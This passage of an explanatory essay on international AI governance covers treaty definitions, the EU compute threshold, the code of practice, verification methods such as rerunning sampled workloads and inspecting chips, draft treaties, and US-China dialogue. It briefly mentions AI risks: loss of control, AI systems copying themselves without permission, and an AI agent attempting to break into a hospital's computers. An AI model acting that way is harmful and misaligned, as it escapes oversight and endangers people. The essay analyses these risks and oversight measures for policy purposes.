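| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 |
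| Effect on environments | "influencing" | "can influence" | "may influence" | "can influence" |
| Autonomy | systems "operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | same as OECD 2023 | systems "operate with varying levels" |

The change to "explicit or implicit" matters because a model can learn a goal from its training data that nobody ever wrote down.

The convention's drafts show that the negotiators borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. A draft of July 2023 still described AI systems as algorithmic systems that use statistical or other mathematical methods. After the OECD revised its definition, the negotiators switched to the new wording. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) names the OECD among the bodies involved in the talks and credits its definition.

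EU lawmakers were more selective. They kept the phrase "operate with varying levels" in the AI Act, although the OECD had dropped it because readers might think that a single system's autonomy goes up and down. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text expecting the EU to use it, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*.

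A definition sets a treaty's scope but not what governments must do. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security, and both provisions came from bargaining. In 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed eleven Council of Europe members among the signatories, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. No state had ratified the convention by then.

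### A threshold for training compute

The AI Act also contains a number that grew out of research papers. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition. For most language models they estimate it as

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

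That is just above the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators could start with a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden adopted that figure in October for a reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in 2025. Also in October 2023, Bengio and other experts called for a treaty with global compute thresholds, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that December. Researchers had supplied the unit and the idea of a threshold, but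 none had shown that danger begins at 10²⁵. The most powerful systems of 2024 used about that much compute, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), so the figure separated the largest models from the rest.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 16-fold in two years, and the threshold soon covers models far behind the most advanced. It can also miss capable models. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 5 × 10²⁴ three years later, half the threshold. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a model can gain abilities without new training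 by computing for longer when it answers. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain for such thresholds to work.

The threshold is still useful in practice because a regulator can estimate compute before training ends, when nobody can yet test the model. The Act also lets the Commission change the figure without new legislation, much as the ozone treaty's parties can adjust their annexes.

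### Independent experts write a code of practice

The Act only outlined the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write a code of practice that explained how to meet those duties. They led four working groups, and Bengio chaired the one on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others could comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July, about ten weeks late.

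These experts wrote the whole document, whereas the atmospheric scientists of 1987 gave diplomats numbers to insert. Even so, the list of systemic risks shrank from six to four. The first draft named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, assessing discrimination was no longer mandatory for every developer, and civil society groups objected. The final code requires developers to assess weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The shorter list fits the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also suited developers, who had their own workshops with the chairs.

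Companies can choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Of these texts, only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. The OECD's recommendation is not binding. The AI Act is an EU law, and the code is a voluntary way to comply with it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) makes the Act's status clear in recommending that the EU also join the convention.

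### What researchers would verify, and how

None of these texts limits how much a country may train or use AI, so researchers who study how to verify such limits have had to guess what a treaty would require. Most start with compute, because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

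| Claim to verify | Possible means | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| how many AI chips a country has, and where | sales records, inspections, chips that report their location | whether smuggled chips would escape the count |
| how large a training run is | notice to cloud companies, records of chip use, power meters, network monitors | runs that a developer splits between sites or countries |
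| a data centre only runs models and does not train them | recording network traffic and repeating a sample of the work | use beyond small pilot systems |
| a model in use is the one that passed its safety tests | repeating a sample of its answers, or secure hardware that runs code both sides have checked | protection against a government's best hackers |

Repeating the work is the most direct of these methods. Equipment on the network cables stores a short digital fingerprint of the data that passes through. Inspectors later pick some tasks at random and rerun them on a computer both sides trust, using the model the operator declared. If the results do not match the fingerprint, the operator was running something else. If 1 per cent of tasks are falsely declared and inspectors rerun 300 tasks, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But the method cannot find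 an undeclared data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification that could back each other up. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections could often replace them. Such inspections would require governments to let rivals into their most valuable data centres.

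Experts disagree widely about the hardware. The UN board heard estimates that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Amodo (2026), an engineering firm that develops such equipment and so has an interest in the field's growth, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot of the recomputation method on one rack of chips. The paper also describes tests at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the failures. These tests would be better evidence than a developer's own demonstration. Cankaya, who wants much more of this research, says in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that it is still in its infancy.

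Better instruments may not be enough to verify compliance. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. To check these declarations, each side needs records of how the other uses its chips, but those records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which of its sites do military work. A government that fears spying will restrict the data. The other side then has more doubts, and opponents of the agreement there can demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes designing equipment that reveals only whether a party complied and letting the inspected party check what the equipment recorded. He calls it conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

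### Treaties that researchers have drafted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has written treaty text. It considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its governance team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Governments would track AI chips and keep any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or weaken verification.

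The proposal acknowledges that countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. Inspectors would have to interview scientists and rely on informants, and nobody has tested how well that would work.

A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the articles as illustrations, which is a reasonable way to use a draft. Gardiner's sediment formula also began as one geologist's proposal, but a group of governments already wanted what it offered, whereas no government has yet asked for MIRI's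 limits.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, started instead by analysing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time. These organisations were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

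Based on this, they propose a new organisation with a global monitoring network, inspections as a second layer, and automatic challenges when monitoring data look suspicious, so that no government has to accuse another. The evidence supports using international inspectors better than it supports the rest of the design, since it shows what past negotiators chose, not whether those choices worked. Staffing would also be difficult. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at an AI company may earn $500,000 or more.

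### An AI counterpart to the seismologists' group

Supporters of AI verification often point to the seismologists who designed the test-ban network. Tim Fist, in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, cites seismic monitoring as a technology that made an agreement possible. This overstates the case a little, because the technology was good enough for years before governments decided to negotiate. Daley uses the example more carefully, as evidence that joint testing can start before governments agree on a treaty. He thinks an AI group could not take two decades. It would need short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which companies, chip makers and independent scientists measured what the equipment detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

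AI experts could practise detection on the ordinary training runs that companies carry out all the time, as seismologists could on earthquakes. One team could hide a large run among routine work while another tried to find it.

The differences are larger. Earthquake recordings contain few secrets, whereas records of a training run may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The scope of a treaty is also unclear, as it is in nuclear disarmament. An AI agreement might require countries to declare large runs, cap them or ban a kind of research, and each would need different equipment. A group could start with methods that serve several of these purposes, such as counting chips.

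There is also no government mandate yet like the one the seismologists had. The more detailed plans are national. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a verification programme at one of the US Department of Energy's laboratories, possibly in collaboration with similar efforts abroad. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists in unofficial talks with China and giving Sandia's own monitoring centre a leading role. It would be hard to persuade China to accept American equipment that only Americans had tested.

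### Do AI researchers form an epistemic community?

Some prominent AI scientists in China and the West come close to sharing the values, causal beliefs, tests of knowledge and policy aim that Haas's definition requires. In September 2024 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, met in Venice with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and others. *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (IT-Online, 2024) reports that they agreed on emergency plans, on safety cases that developers must present before releasing the most capable models, and on research to let states verify safety claims. Senior Chinese scientists had signed an earlier statement from the same series of meetings that called for bans on autonomous cyberattacks and on AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

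Expert statements become less specific as more people sign them. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the statement did not specify any red lines.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student-journal prize essay, argues that joint research between the two countries grew while policy cooperation broke down. Its example is a glossary shared by Brookings and Tsinghua. Shared terms would help anyone who later drafted a treaty in two languages.

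Scientists disagree mainly about what causes AI incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to humanity. The signatories conceded part of this, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If LeCun is right, ordinary security rules would prevent most of the harm, and a treaty focused on loss of control would address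 the wrong problem.

Researchers also disagree about how quickly AI will advance and change society. The Venice group expected highly capable systems within decades, but thought they could arrive at any moment. Some researchers worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes progress very fast by speeding up the research that improves it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They prefer to make society more resilient, and warn that restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power. This objection applies directly to MIRI's draft, but has less force against a duty to report incidents.

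Like the economists in Haas's example, AI researchers as a whole are therefore too divided to qualify. The smaller group that works on verification is a better candidate. Its members want an enforceable agreement to be possible, and most believe compute is the best place to start. They also work closely together. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for instance, co-wrote one of the main verification studies and took part in the UN board's expert discussion. But they have no common test for whether a method is good enough, as their estimates for hardware show, and they disagree about whether a treaty should stop AI development or only give warning of it.

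### Official talks by late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

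The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Experts therefore had no text on it to influence. Trump also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

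Public descriptions of the dialogue mention no formal role for independent scientists. Officials will probably need specialists from government institutes and companies to discuss testing methods. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think-tank proposal, would put technical officials and industry representatives in permanent subgroups. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that government experts meet regularly to share research on risk, and advises against treating these exchanges as negotiations. Such exchanges would resemble the seismologists' early work, which also committed no government to a treaty.

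The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may need expert drafting first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would have to decide, for example, whether to report an AI agent that tried and failed to break into a foreign hospital's computers.
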